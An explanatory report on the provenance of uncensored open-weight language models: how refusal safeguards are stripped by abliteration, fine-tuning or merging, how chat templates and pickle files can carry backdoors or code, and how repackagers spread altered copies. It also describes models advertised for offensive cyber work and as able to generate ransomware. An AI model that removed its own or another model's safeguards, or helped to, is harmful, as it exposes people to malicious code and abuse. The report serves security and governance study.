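# Provenance of uncensored open-weight models: documented releases, anonymous uploads and the risks of untrusted weights

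## What a downloaded model contains and what its provenance can show

A large language model is software that writes text one piece at a time. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that the software combines with the incoming text to choose the next piece. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with the models behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that such a developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer can do none of this with a copy someone has already downloaded. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note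 that developers mostly withhold the training code and data, so a downloader can't simply retrain the model to check whether they get the same weights.

Developers also train their chat models to refuse some requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report, describes the large workforces that teach the big companies' closed models when and how to refuse. Open-weight models have these guardrails too, but anyone with the weights can produce an uncensored model by changing them until the refusals stop. One popular method is abliteration, which edits the weights directly without ordinary retraining. NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, up from about 600 in 2024. The people NPR spoke to named cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses. The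 report also mentions pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

Uncensored models have been altered by a third party, who is often known only by an account name. A model's provenance is the checkable record of its lineage, the changes made to it, its publisher and the integrity of its files.

### What is in a repository

A model usually comes as a repository, one published folder of files on a hosting site. A typical repository holds:

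- the weights, in one or several files that make up nearly all of the download;
- a configuration file, which gives the number of layers, their sizes and whatever else a program needs to put the weights in their places;
- a tokenizer, the table by which a program cuts text into numbered pieces (tokens), since the model works only on numbers;
- a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads;
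- sometimes scripts, usually in Python, for a model that standard software cannot run unaided;
- a model card, the text in which the publisher states the model's origin, making, tests and terms of use.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chat template is a small program with conditions and loops that runs at every request, so anyone who alters it can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

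On Hugging Face, the model card is a file called README.md that begins with a block of structured fields. One field is for the base model, from which the publisher made the new one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader types in the name of another repository, and the site then displays the link and lists the new model under its stated parent as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on file of extra weights), a merge or a quantised copy. The uploader declares the base model, so a false name would look the same on the page as a true one.

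Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and many models have none. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of the whole site, found cards on 67.04% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. Structured lineage is rarer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models, of which 29.6% had a base-model tag and 7.1% had a named training dataset. The 29.6% is not a compliance rate, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to declare. Many of these repositories are also probably of no interest to anyone, since only 7.7% had even one "like". Among the 500 most-downloaded models, however, Chae and colleagues found cards on 498.

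### File formats and quantisation

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects to disk, and for years it was the default for models made with PyTorch, the most common toolkit. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions can import and call functions, so loading a pickle from a stranger can run code that the stranger wrote. Hugging Face scans every uploaded pickle, displays the functions it imports and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that the scan is not foolproof. Pickle is still in use, and *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits' announcement of a scanning tool, describes this as a pervasive security problem.

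Hugging Face designed the safetensors format as a replacement. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a short plain-text header followed by raw numbers, with nothing in the file for a computer to execute. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside check of this claim. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. This is good evidence that loading a safetensors file is safe, but it has no bearing on how the model behaves when it runs or on any script in the same repository.

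GGUF puts into one file what a repository spreads over several. The file starts with named settings, including the tokenizer and the chat template, followed by the weights. People who run models on their own computers mostly use this format, and they may never see the rest of the repository. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides fields for the author, the person who quantised the model, the source repository and each parent model, and it recommends the source fields for tracking provenance. None of these fields is required. The compulsory general fields cover only the architecture and two technical values, so a file with no stated author or origin is still valid. Anyone can write the fields, so a filled-in one is only as reliable as the base-model tag on a model card.

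Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Rounded to 4 bits each, the same weights take up a little over 4 gigabytes, and the model fits on an ordinary laptop. The rounding permanently discards information and slightly changes the model's answers. It also makes provenance harder to check. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, so a quantised copy's hash will never match the original's, even if the copy was made faithfully. In its specification, the ggml project accepts that rounding may make the numbers differ from the original's, and asks that converters record the deviation.

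Fogel and colleagues observe that the big developers typically release full-precision weights and leave quantisation to volunteers. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories, roughly 89.5% of all quantised releases there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker trained, quantised or merged another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other model's architecture or code. An uncensored GGUF is therefore usually at least two steps from the developer's release, since the refusals were removed and the weights were converted, and different people may have done each.

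### Four questions about an uncensored model

Someone who wants to know what they have downloaded has several questions to answer, and answering one often does not help with the next.

1. Which base model did the maker start from?
2. What did the maker change?
3. Who published the file, and has anyone changed it since?
4. What else does the model do, besides no longer refusing?

A model's maker can document the answers to the first two questions, and others can then test those answers against the weights. The third is handled as in ordinary software distribution, with hashes and signatures. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but cautions that a signature guarantees a file's origin and not its safety.

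Safety belongs under the fourth question, which is the hardest to answer, partly because makers may lie and partly because even an honest maker may not know the answer. Fafuła (2026), *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested models on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, weekly up-or-down calls unrelated to harmful requests, and found that abliteration disturbed the models' disposition there as well. A maker who writes "refusals removed, nothing else touched" on the card can therefore be honest about what they intended and still be wrong about the model. The fourth question also covers deliberate additions, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition appears), which no maker will list on the card.

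### Two uploads of the same model

Suppose two uploads contain the same abliterated model. The first uploader publishes it as safetensors, with a card that lists the base model and its exact revision (the state of its repository on a given date), the method and software version, refusal rates before and after abliteration, scores on some general tests, and a hash for every file. The second uploader quantises the model to a GGUF, puts "uncensored" in the file name, and leaves the card and all the optional fields blank.

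| Question | Documented upload | Bare upload |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model? | A named revision, which the reader can download and compare | A guess from the file name and the architecture field |
| What changed? | A named method, which the reader can look for in the weights | "Uncensored", by a method unknown |
| Who published it, and is it unchanged? | An account, and hashes to hold a download against | An account, and no hash from the maker |
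| What else does it do? | Scores for whatever the maker tested | Nothing, until the reader tests it |

Everything in the middle column is so far only a claim, and a liar could fill in the same card in ten minutes. But the claims are specific enough to test. Anyone with enough computing power can check whether the weights resemble the stated base and whether a second run gives the same scores. If either check fails, the card is false. The hashes offer less protection than they appear to, because they are on the same page as the files and an intruder who took over the account could replace both.

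A reader can compare the bare upload's weights with those of likely base models without the uploader's help, but has to guess the candidates first and has no stated alteration to test. If the second uploader had copied one of the first uploader's files unchanged, the hashes would have matched, and a reader who knew of the first upload could have applied its whole record to the bare copy. Quantisation changed the file, so the hashes don't match. The bare file may still be no more dangerous than the documented one, since both come from the same altered weights. The uploads differ mainly in how much a stranger can find out about them.

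### Anonymity and missing provenance

A reader can compare the weights, recompute the hashes and rerun the tests without knowing the uploader's real name. A signature doesn't require a legal identity either, because it proves only that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. If an account has signed files with the same key for three years, others can examine that history, whoever is behind the account.

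A publisher's real name helps when a claim can't be checked. A reader who can't verify that a fine-tuning dataset was free of planted examples might reasonably give more credit to a company that would face a lawsuit or a ruined reputation if it weren't. But this is trust in the publisher, and even a well-known publisher may document very little. Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models and found that the count tracked the developer's habits, while popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, were among both the sparsely and the thoroughly documented. Safety keywords are a crude measure and only a loose proxy for provenance, but Chae and colleagues also report, on lineage itself, that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models' outputs they trained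 on. Download counts are therefore a poor substitute for a provenance record, although Fogel and colleagues say that users treat high counts as an informal sign of safety.

### Provenance as a matter of degree

Most uploads fall between the two invented ones. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) graded the public evidence of a model's origin on a four-step scale. The lowest step is no usable sign of a parent model. The second is a passing clue to a family, such as a family name in the text, the third is family evidence that matches an inventory of known models, and the highest is an explicit statement of the parent. When experts audited 200 cases, the evidence was good enough to place the model in a family in 158 (79%), but identified a particular parent in only 56 (28%). The audit was designed to calibrate the grading, so these percentages are not estimates for Hugging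 Face as a whole.

The gap between 79% and 28% matters a good deal for an uncensored model. A reader who knows only that a file is some kind of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, can judge roughly what it can do and which licence might apply, but can't work out what the uncensorer changed. That requires the weight difference, which is the derivative's weights minus the base model's. Subtracting the weights of a sibling model or the wrong revision would mix the original developer's changes with the uncensorer's.

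A record can also document one part of a model's history thoroughly and omit another. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises anyone who uploads a quantised version to link it to the original and document differences in performance. A careful repackager, an account that converts and republishes other people's models, might do both and add a hash for each file. If the original is an uncensored model whose maker documented nothing, the reader then knows exactly which file the repackager converted, but not which base model it came from or how its maker changed it.

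## Who publishes uncensored models and how copies spread

An uncensored model usually passes through several developers and distributors before anyone chats with it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs, traces one example. The French developer Mistral AI published Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, then commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, to make a version that rarely refuses requests. Repackagers uploaded 73 converted copies of this version to Hugging Face, and 77 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub use either the model or Venice's paid service. People who use these applications may not know that Mistral AI trained the underlying model.

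### What each step can lose

The developer's repository is normally the easiest point in the chain to check, because it has a known publisher, dated revisions and full-precision weights. The person who removes the refusals, whom 10a Labs calls a producer, knows which revision they started from and which tool or training data they used. If they don't record this, nobody further along the chain can supply it. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the metadata of 21% of original uncensored models. For another 17%, the metadata indicated abliteration but not a particular tool. Merges are even harder to trace, because they blend the weights of several models and a reader has to identify all of them.

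The repackager then converts the model, often to GGUF. The new files' hashes don't match the producer's, and the copy lacks the producer's model card unless the repackager includes it. A base-model tag on the copy may name only the producer's repository, so the reader has to check there for the original model. If the producer gave the model an invented name and declared no base, the reader can't trace it any further. 10a Labs could not identify the base of 6.3% of its Hugging Face entries, and most of these were repackaged copies of models with invented names.

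Copies can also lack the original's access conditions. Some publishers require users to log in before downloading a model, but Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that third parties who rehost it don't necessarily require this.

Many models then reach a registry such as Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer and fetches them from its catalogue with a single command. A user who only types that command may never see the producer's model card or the repository's history, which are on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms.

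Uncensored models end up in applications. 10a Labs identified 1,643 on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Their instructions mention Ollama in 43% of cases and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. 30% of the applications use Dolphin models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Ollama offering them by default. An automated classifier labeled 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

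Users can examine the model file when an application runs on their own machine, but not when they use a hosted service. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser or a programming interface. Its customers never receive the weights, so they can't compute a hash or compare the model with its stated base, and they have to rely on the operator to tell them which model they are using.

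### Producers and repackagers in the 10a Labs study

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models using 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidate repositories. 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates, 30.3% of which were rejected as false hits. Of the rest, 3,471 were classed as original uncensored models, 8,164 as compressed copies, and 725 as merges and datasets.

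Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, an average of more than nine each. The rest average fewer than two.

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, and 61% of them had published only one. It also counted at least 1,011 repackagers, but three accounts made 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). The owner of the RichardErkhov account identifies as part of "Team mradermacher", so one team may be responsible for about 40% of all the copies.

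Producers and repackagers are mostly different people, with an overlap of 24%. A typical repackager therefore can't vouch for how the producer altered the weights, and some may not look closely at what they convert. Mradermacher runs a semi-automated operation and takes public requests, with roughly 3,000 discussions so far. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, 6% of them uncensored. Probably no one examined each one, so a conversion from such an account is poor evidence that the source model is safe.

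If the three largest repackagers always recorded the exact source revision and the hash of the source files, about half of the copies would have a usable link to the previous step. But this concentration also means that an intruder who took over one of these accounts could reach users of hundreds or thousands of models.

The supply of originals has also grown quickly. Producers made about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release of Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In the first quarter of 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 in the same period. People no longer need to understand how a model works internally to publish an altered one, so some newer producers may be unable to explain what their tool changed.

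These numbers have serious limits. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and 10a Labs did not check its answers against human judgements or measure how many uncensored models it missed. The study counts repositories, several of which may contain the same weights. It also leaves out private repositories and other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

The figures of 21% and 6.3% probably understate the gaps in documentation. A keyword search works best on models that someone has labelled, so it could easily miss an upload with an uninformative name and no model card. A resolved base may also be only a family, such as Llama or Qwen, and not the exact parent model.

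### Why the counts differ

Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and model cards for terms such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay", then filtering out other kinds of model, such as image generators. The term "roleplay" could also catch models that still refuse harmful requests. To check the labels, he tested 20 altered models on unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. This is good evidence about the kinds of model he selected, but it can't establish that all 8,608 repositories contain uncensored models.

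10a Labs reports this work's results slightly differently. It gives a compliance rate of 74.1%, which comes from an earlier preprint, and says that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the models. In the published article, the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of *downloads*. One person may download a model repeatedly, so download counts don't show how many people use a model, and Hugging Face hides or doesn't track the figures for some repositories.

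Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models whose cards don't describe them as uncensored. They collected 17,104 models and drew a graph that linked each one to the models and datasets listed in its metadata. They trained a classifier to label each model from its description and its links in the graph. For instance, one model's card didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material, so the model was probably uncensored. The classifier labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored. The team tested 84 of these on harmful prompts and considered all of them confirmed as uncensored, with an average compliance rate of 69.29%.

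This method correctly classified 98.85% of models with known labels, compared with 74.18% for keyword matching, which is a reason to doubt keyword counts. But the labelled models had fairly clear descriptions, and the graph also depends on metadata. A file that names neither a base model nor a dataset has no links to follow, so the classifier probably does worse on the models with the least documented provenance.

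A larger problem for comparison is that Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as "uncensored", even if nobody removed any. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI published without moderation mechanisms. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if someone intentionally altered its safety behaviour.

| Study | Data up to | What the total includes | Total |
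|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including compressed copies and some developers' own releases | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Text-model repositories that match a list of terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Intentionally altered models, with compressed copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |

The totals therefore can't show growth from one study to the next. The 3,471 originals are the closest estimate of how many times someone made a new uncensored model, while a count of available files should include the copies. The press figures use different definitions. NPR counted only abliterated models, while Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July but includes models with the tags "uncensored" and "heretic".

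### Hugging Face's rules and the October removal

Hugging Face prohibits "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas' copy of the full policy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, is dated April 10, 2025. The policy lets the company remove content and suspend accounts. It also requires uploaders to take steps in advance to reduce the risk that a model could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read strictly, this requirement could cover many uncensored models, since refusals help reduce that risk.

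Lin and colleagues say that, in practice, Hugging Face intervenes only after users report a model. They found a "Not-For-All-Audience" mark on 16.52% of the models they had labelled uncensored, and took the mark to mean that Hugging Face had flagged a policy violation.

Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". GLM-5.3 was developed by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Zhipu's American competitor Anthropic, found GLM-5.3 highly capable of building cyber exploits on its own. They say this capability can help defenders as well as attackers.

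Many other uncensored models were still online when Stokel-Walker wrote in November. The same uploader offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted conditions, and claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts advertised models for offensive security work. One model's makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

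Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. The policy's phrase "designed to" makes the uploader's purpose important, and the easiest evidence of purpose is what the uploader wrote. If moderators judge models by their names and cards, uploaders have a reason to document them less. The October removal is consistent with this approach, but Hugging Face left up other openly advertised models, so wording alone can't explain its decisions.

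Hugging Face may also change hands, as Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Stokel-Walker writes as if the purchase were complete, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that it was still pending. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia has committed in a filing to let users keep uploading and downloading models of their choosing, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices". Those practices include occasional unexplained removals, so the commitment doesn't settle how uncensored models will be treated.

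### When a repository disappears

If Hugging Face or the producer deletes an uncensored model after a repackager has converted it to GGUF, the GGUF still works. Its page may still name the producer's repository, but the link is dead, and the original model card and full-precision weights are gone. A reader can still compare the rounded copy with a suspected base model, but can't check whether the repackager converted the producer's file faithfully without the original file. If the repackager left the source fields blank, the reader may not learn that someone else produced the model.

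10a Labs argues that removing original models does little to reduce their availability, and gives Triangle104 as an example. The account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 compressed models persist as downstream copies. It doesn't say who removed the account or why, and it gives no count of surviving copies.

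Triangle104 was also a repackager, so its disappearance did not in itself delete any producer's original. Someone who downloaded one of its files may still find the original in the producer's repository, provided the file or its name identifies the source. Triangle104's converted files are gone from its repositories, along with the pages where it could have stated which model it converted and how. The case is good evidence that a large part of the public record can vanish at once, but it gives little indication of how many copies survive a removal.

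The spread of image-generating models is better documented. Civitai, a site for sharing such models, deleted at least 50,000 that recreated the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded some of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The reporter could trace them only because Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data from Civitai and supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models.

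### The dispute over hosting

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He objects to restrictions on political grounds, telling NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Others make a practical case from cybersecurity. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), which reports on a cyberattack against Hugging Face, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" in the middle of an incident. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models. His example supports a narrower conclusion than Weidmann's, since a defender may need a model that analyses malicious code without needing one that never refuses.

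Critics reply that hosting makes these models available to people who would not have made their own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering the result to everyone is a different matter.

Much of the disagreement is about whether convenience makes a difference, and the application data suggest that it does. 10a Labs found that people created about 30 GitHub applications using uncensored models each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic multiplied the number of originals, and coincided with Ollama's development as a way to distribute models. This timing supports Woodward's view that easy access matters but doesn't prove it, since interest in AI applications may have been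 growing anyway. It also suggests that removing a model from Hugging Face would achieve little if Ollama still offered a copy.

Removing models can also make provenance harder to trace. All three studies depended on public metadata on Hugging Face, and Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing to keep his tool available even if the large platforms take abliterated models down. If producers moved to private channels, researchers would lose many of the cards, tags and account histories they now use to trace a file. A host can restrict a model without erasing its record. For example, users must accept conditions to access the files of the abliterated GLM-5.3 that remained after October.

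## What a documented release states and what an anonymous one omits

People remove refusals from language models in three main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example conversations that contain no refusals. Direct weight editing, which includes abliteration, applies a calculated change to the weights that suppresses refusal. Merging blends the weights of several models, at least one of which is usually uncensored already.

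Whatever the method, an outsider checking the maker's account needs to know the exact revision of the base model, because developers sometimes change a repository after release. They also need scores on the same tests from before and after the model was modified, and the numerical precision of the published weights. Fine-tuning and many editing tools make random choices, so the card should give the random seed, a number that lets a program repeat those choices. The other details needed depend on the method.

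| Method | What the card should also record | What an outsider can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The dataset and its version, and the training software | Whether the data fits the description, and whether a second run gives a similar model |
| Direct weight editing | The tool and its version, the prompts it used, and the parts of the model it changed | Whether the model differs from its base only in those parts |
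| Merging | Every parent model with its revision, and how much each contributed | Whether the same blend gives the same weights |

Outsiders can check a claim about which weights were directly edited. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reports that his edits changed only two kinds of matrix (a rectangular block of weights) in certain layers of each model. Anyone with the right base model can compare its weights with the edited model's and see whether everything else is identical. Fine-tuning often changes nearly every weight a little, so the comparison alone gives much less information about what the maker trained on.

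### From published datasets to automatic records

Eric Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored (2023) was one of the first well-known uncensored models. Hartford fine-tuned it on a dataset from which he had filtered the refusals, and he also published the filtered data. Readers could inspect the training examples, which they can't do with most companies' models.

The next year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, showed in 13 chat models that refusal depends largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity, and that an edit to the weights can suppress it. A maker who uses this method has no new training dataset to publish, so the documentation has to describe the software and settings instead.

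Heretic, the tool behind much of the recent growth in uncensored models, automatically generates part of a model's provenance record as a model card. *reaper-abliteration analysis*, a web page about a dispute over Heretic's code, reproduces the card template from version 1.2.0. The card links to the base model, gives Heretic's version and the parameters of the edit, and compares the altered model with the original on two measures. Even a producer who couldn't explain any of this gets a fairly informative card. However, the link goes to the base model's repository, not to a particular revision.

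Later versions of Heretic record more. Version 1.3.0 introduced reproducible runs and built-in benchmarks. Young used version 2.0 and uploaded most of his models with a folder containing the configuration, the log of the search for a good edit, a list of the required software and checksums of the weights. Heretic can repeat the run from this folder.

This is nearly enough to rebuild a model, but the result may not be identical. Young recreated 46 models from their stored settings and counted their refusals on the 100 prompts that Heretic had used during the search. In 37 cases the count was within two of the original. Reproduction was least reliable for one method that has to recalculate its edit each time. When Young recalculated the edit on a different graphics processor (GPU) from the one used in the search, the count shifted by five to nine refusals, compared with at most two on the same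 machine.

The seed can make an even larger difference. When Young repeated ten searches on two small models with a new seed, the share of harmful prompts refused changed in all ten. The median change was 9.4 percentage points, and one was 25.2. Two people could therefore use the same tool and base model, report everything except the seed, and publish noticeably different models.

### A traceable release

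Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested whether newer models resist refusal removal better than older ones. He used Heretic to alter five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one, and found that the answer depended on the pair and the method. His release is one of the better examples of how to document uncensored models.

Of the 46 altered models, 36 are openly available on Hugging Face. Young also published the code, the configuration of every run, the search logs and the labels that automatic judges gave to each response. He kept the models' responses to harmful prompts private.

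Young withheld the five versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B because its terms may forbid their distribution. Another five are behind a gate. They were made from OLMo-2-32B, the only base model in the study for which he had found no public abliterated version by anyone else. The gate approves every request automatically, but users have to log in and share their contact details with him. He acknowledges that this records access without limiting who can get the weights.

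He justifies releasing the others by saying that comparable models were already public, although he doesn't claim that those were equally effective. He also argues that a rebuilt model may differ slightly, so other researchers need the actual weights to repeat his tests or to try defences and detectors on a fixed target.

The records include complications that a shorter card would have left out. Mistral AI's official repository for Mistral-Small-3.2 lacked some files that Heretic needed, so Young started from another account's copy. He names the exact revision of that copy and reports that its ten weight files have the same hashes as the official ones. A reader can check that the hashes match without trusting either Young or the other account.

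Even so, the release has gaps. Young included the rebuild folder for only three of his methods, because the others need a modified version of Heretic. The model cards don't mention his paper or give the exact version of the modified code, which is in the separate run records. Heretic's configuration files don't specify which revision of the prompt datasets to use, so a later run could use different prompts if someone updated the datasets.

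A documented release can also describe its changes imprecisely. Young writes that, in general, all the weights outside the edited matrices are the base model's. But his versions of Qwen3.5-4B also lack 15 blocks of weights and store 48 others at lower precision. These differences are a side effect of exporting the model, and they alter its output probabilities even without the edits. He discloses this in a note on a different measurement. A reader who knew only the general description would find dozens of unexplained differences from the base model and might reasonably suspect tampering.

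### Testing the claims on model cards

A refusal rate on a model card can be accurate and still mislead, because it depends on the prompts and on what counts as a refusal. Young tested eight uncensored models published by others, using 972 harmful prompts. WildGuard, a language model trained to judge such responses, classed 6.4% of the responses as refusals. A search of the same responses for Heretic's list of stock refusal phrases flagged 22.9%. Some of the disagreement comes from long answers that comply but add a disclaimer near the end. No human checked the labels, so Young can't say which figure is closer to the truth, and a model's maker could honestly report either.

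The choice of prompts matters at least as much. An account called heretic-org reports on its card for an altered Qwen3.8-27B that the model refused none of 100 prompts. In Young's test, it refused 26.4%. The card may still be accurate, because Heretic uses those 100 prompts to choose between possible edits, which biases the final score on them toward fewer refusals. Young's own two runs with the same default settings produced models that refused 59 and 63 of the 100, but he didn't rerun heretic-org's exact edit.

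The published models weren't generally worse than his, though. Four of the eight refused less than his best model from the same base, and their average scores on ability tests were within one point of the original's.

Claims that a model has lost no ability are hard to prove. Young scored 42 of his altered models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Their average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Because a single benchmark score had a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, he treats differences of one or two points as noise. Tests of this size could therefore miss a small loss. An average can also hide a large loss on one benchmark, such as the 13.2 points that one altered OLMo model lost on a coding benchmark.

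Heretic's cards also report KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Heretic calculates it for only the first token of each answer. Young found practically no correlation between this figure and the change in benchmark scores, so a low value is weak evidence that the model's abilities are intact. A similar measure taken over whole answers did track the losses to some extent.

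On the card for its abliterated Qwen3.5-27B, huihui-ai calls its method a crude proof of concept. By contrast, HauhauCS claimed "0/465 refusals, zero capability loss" on every card, according to *reaper-abliteration analysis*. The account had 22 uncensored models with over 5 million combined monthly downloads in April 2026. When someone asked about the method, HauhauCS said it was private. To check the refusal claim, a reader would need the 465 prompts and the rule for counting refusals. Young's results give reason to doubt that all 22 models lost no capability.

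The page alleges that HauhauCS's tool, reaper-abliteration, is a disguised copy of Heretic. Its anonymous investigators recovered several deleted releases of the tool from a software archive and compared their code with Heretic's. They found 30 of Heretic's 32 refusal phrases reproduced exactly, including oddly truncated ones, and a comment about avoiding duplication "with any fork". Weidmann, Heretic's author, examined the code and called it plagiarism. He is an interested party, and the page gives only one side, but the overlap is hard to explain as coincidence.

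The link between the tool and the models is weaker. HauhauCS never publicly said which tool it used, and the investigators assume it was this one because of the account's name in the code and the timing of the releases. If they are right, users now know roughly what kind of edit HauhauCS made, but only because other people recovered deleted software, and they still don't know the settings for any particular model.

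### How much most model cards record

Few cards come close to Young's standard. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models on Hugging Face, using a language model to read the cards. At least 36% of the models had no card, close to the roughly one third that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a year later. About 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin.

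Many of the remaining cards named only the model at the start of the lineage. After reading 500 cards, the researchers roughly estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. That would be at most about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total, though some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent. The distinction between the direct parent and the original model matters a lot for a merge of five earlier merges, but not for an abliterated official release, where the two are the same.

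*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. A tool that collects a model's documentation into a structured list found a licence for 73% of the models, a dataset for 39%, training settings for 25% and technical limitations for 17%.

The tool also found a statement of intended use for exactly 0% of the repositories, which is hard to believe. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that more than half of a sample of 378 cards had a section on intended use. The tool probably misses this information and may miss other things too. All the lists have a serial number, but it comes from the list's own format and not from the model's publisher. The percentages are best understood as what software can extract from these repositories,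 and a person reading the cards would probably find more.

A detailed model card can also fail to establish where the model came from. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 selected cards described the model's architecture, its evaluation and the computing power it needs. All of this information can be correct even if the card never names the base model or was copied from another repository.

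The Hugging Face repository *dwnmf/heretic-3b* has no model card. Its page shows a Llama-type model with 4 billion weights at 16-bit precision and a chat template, and lists two quantised copies made from it. The name suggests that someone removed the model's refusals with the Heretic tool, but nothing on the page confirms this or explains why a model called "3b" has 4 billion weights. The reason may be innocent, such as rounding or a duplicated block of weights, but a reader would have to open the files to find out.

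### What licences and EU law require

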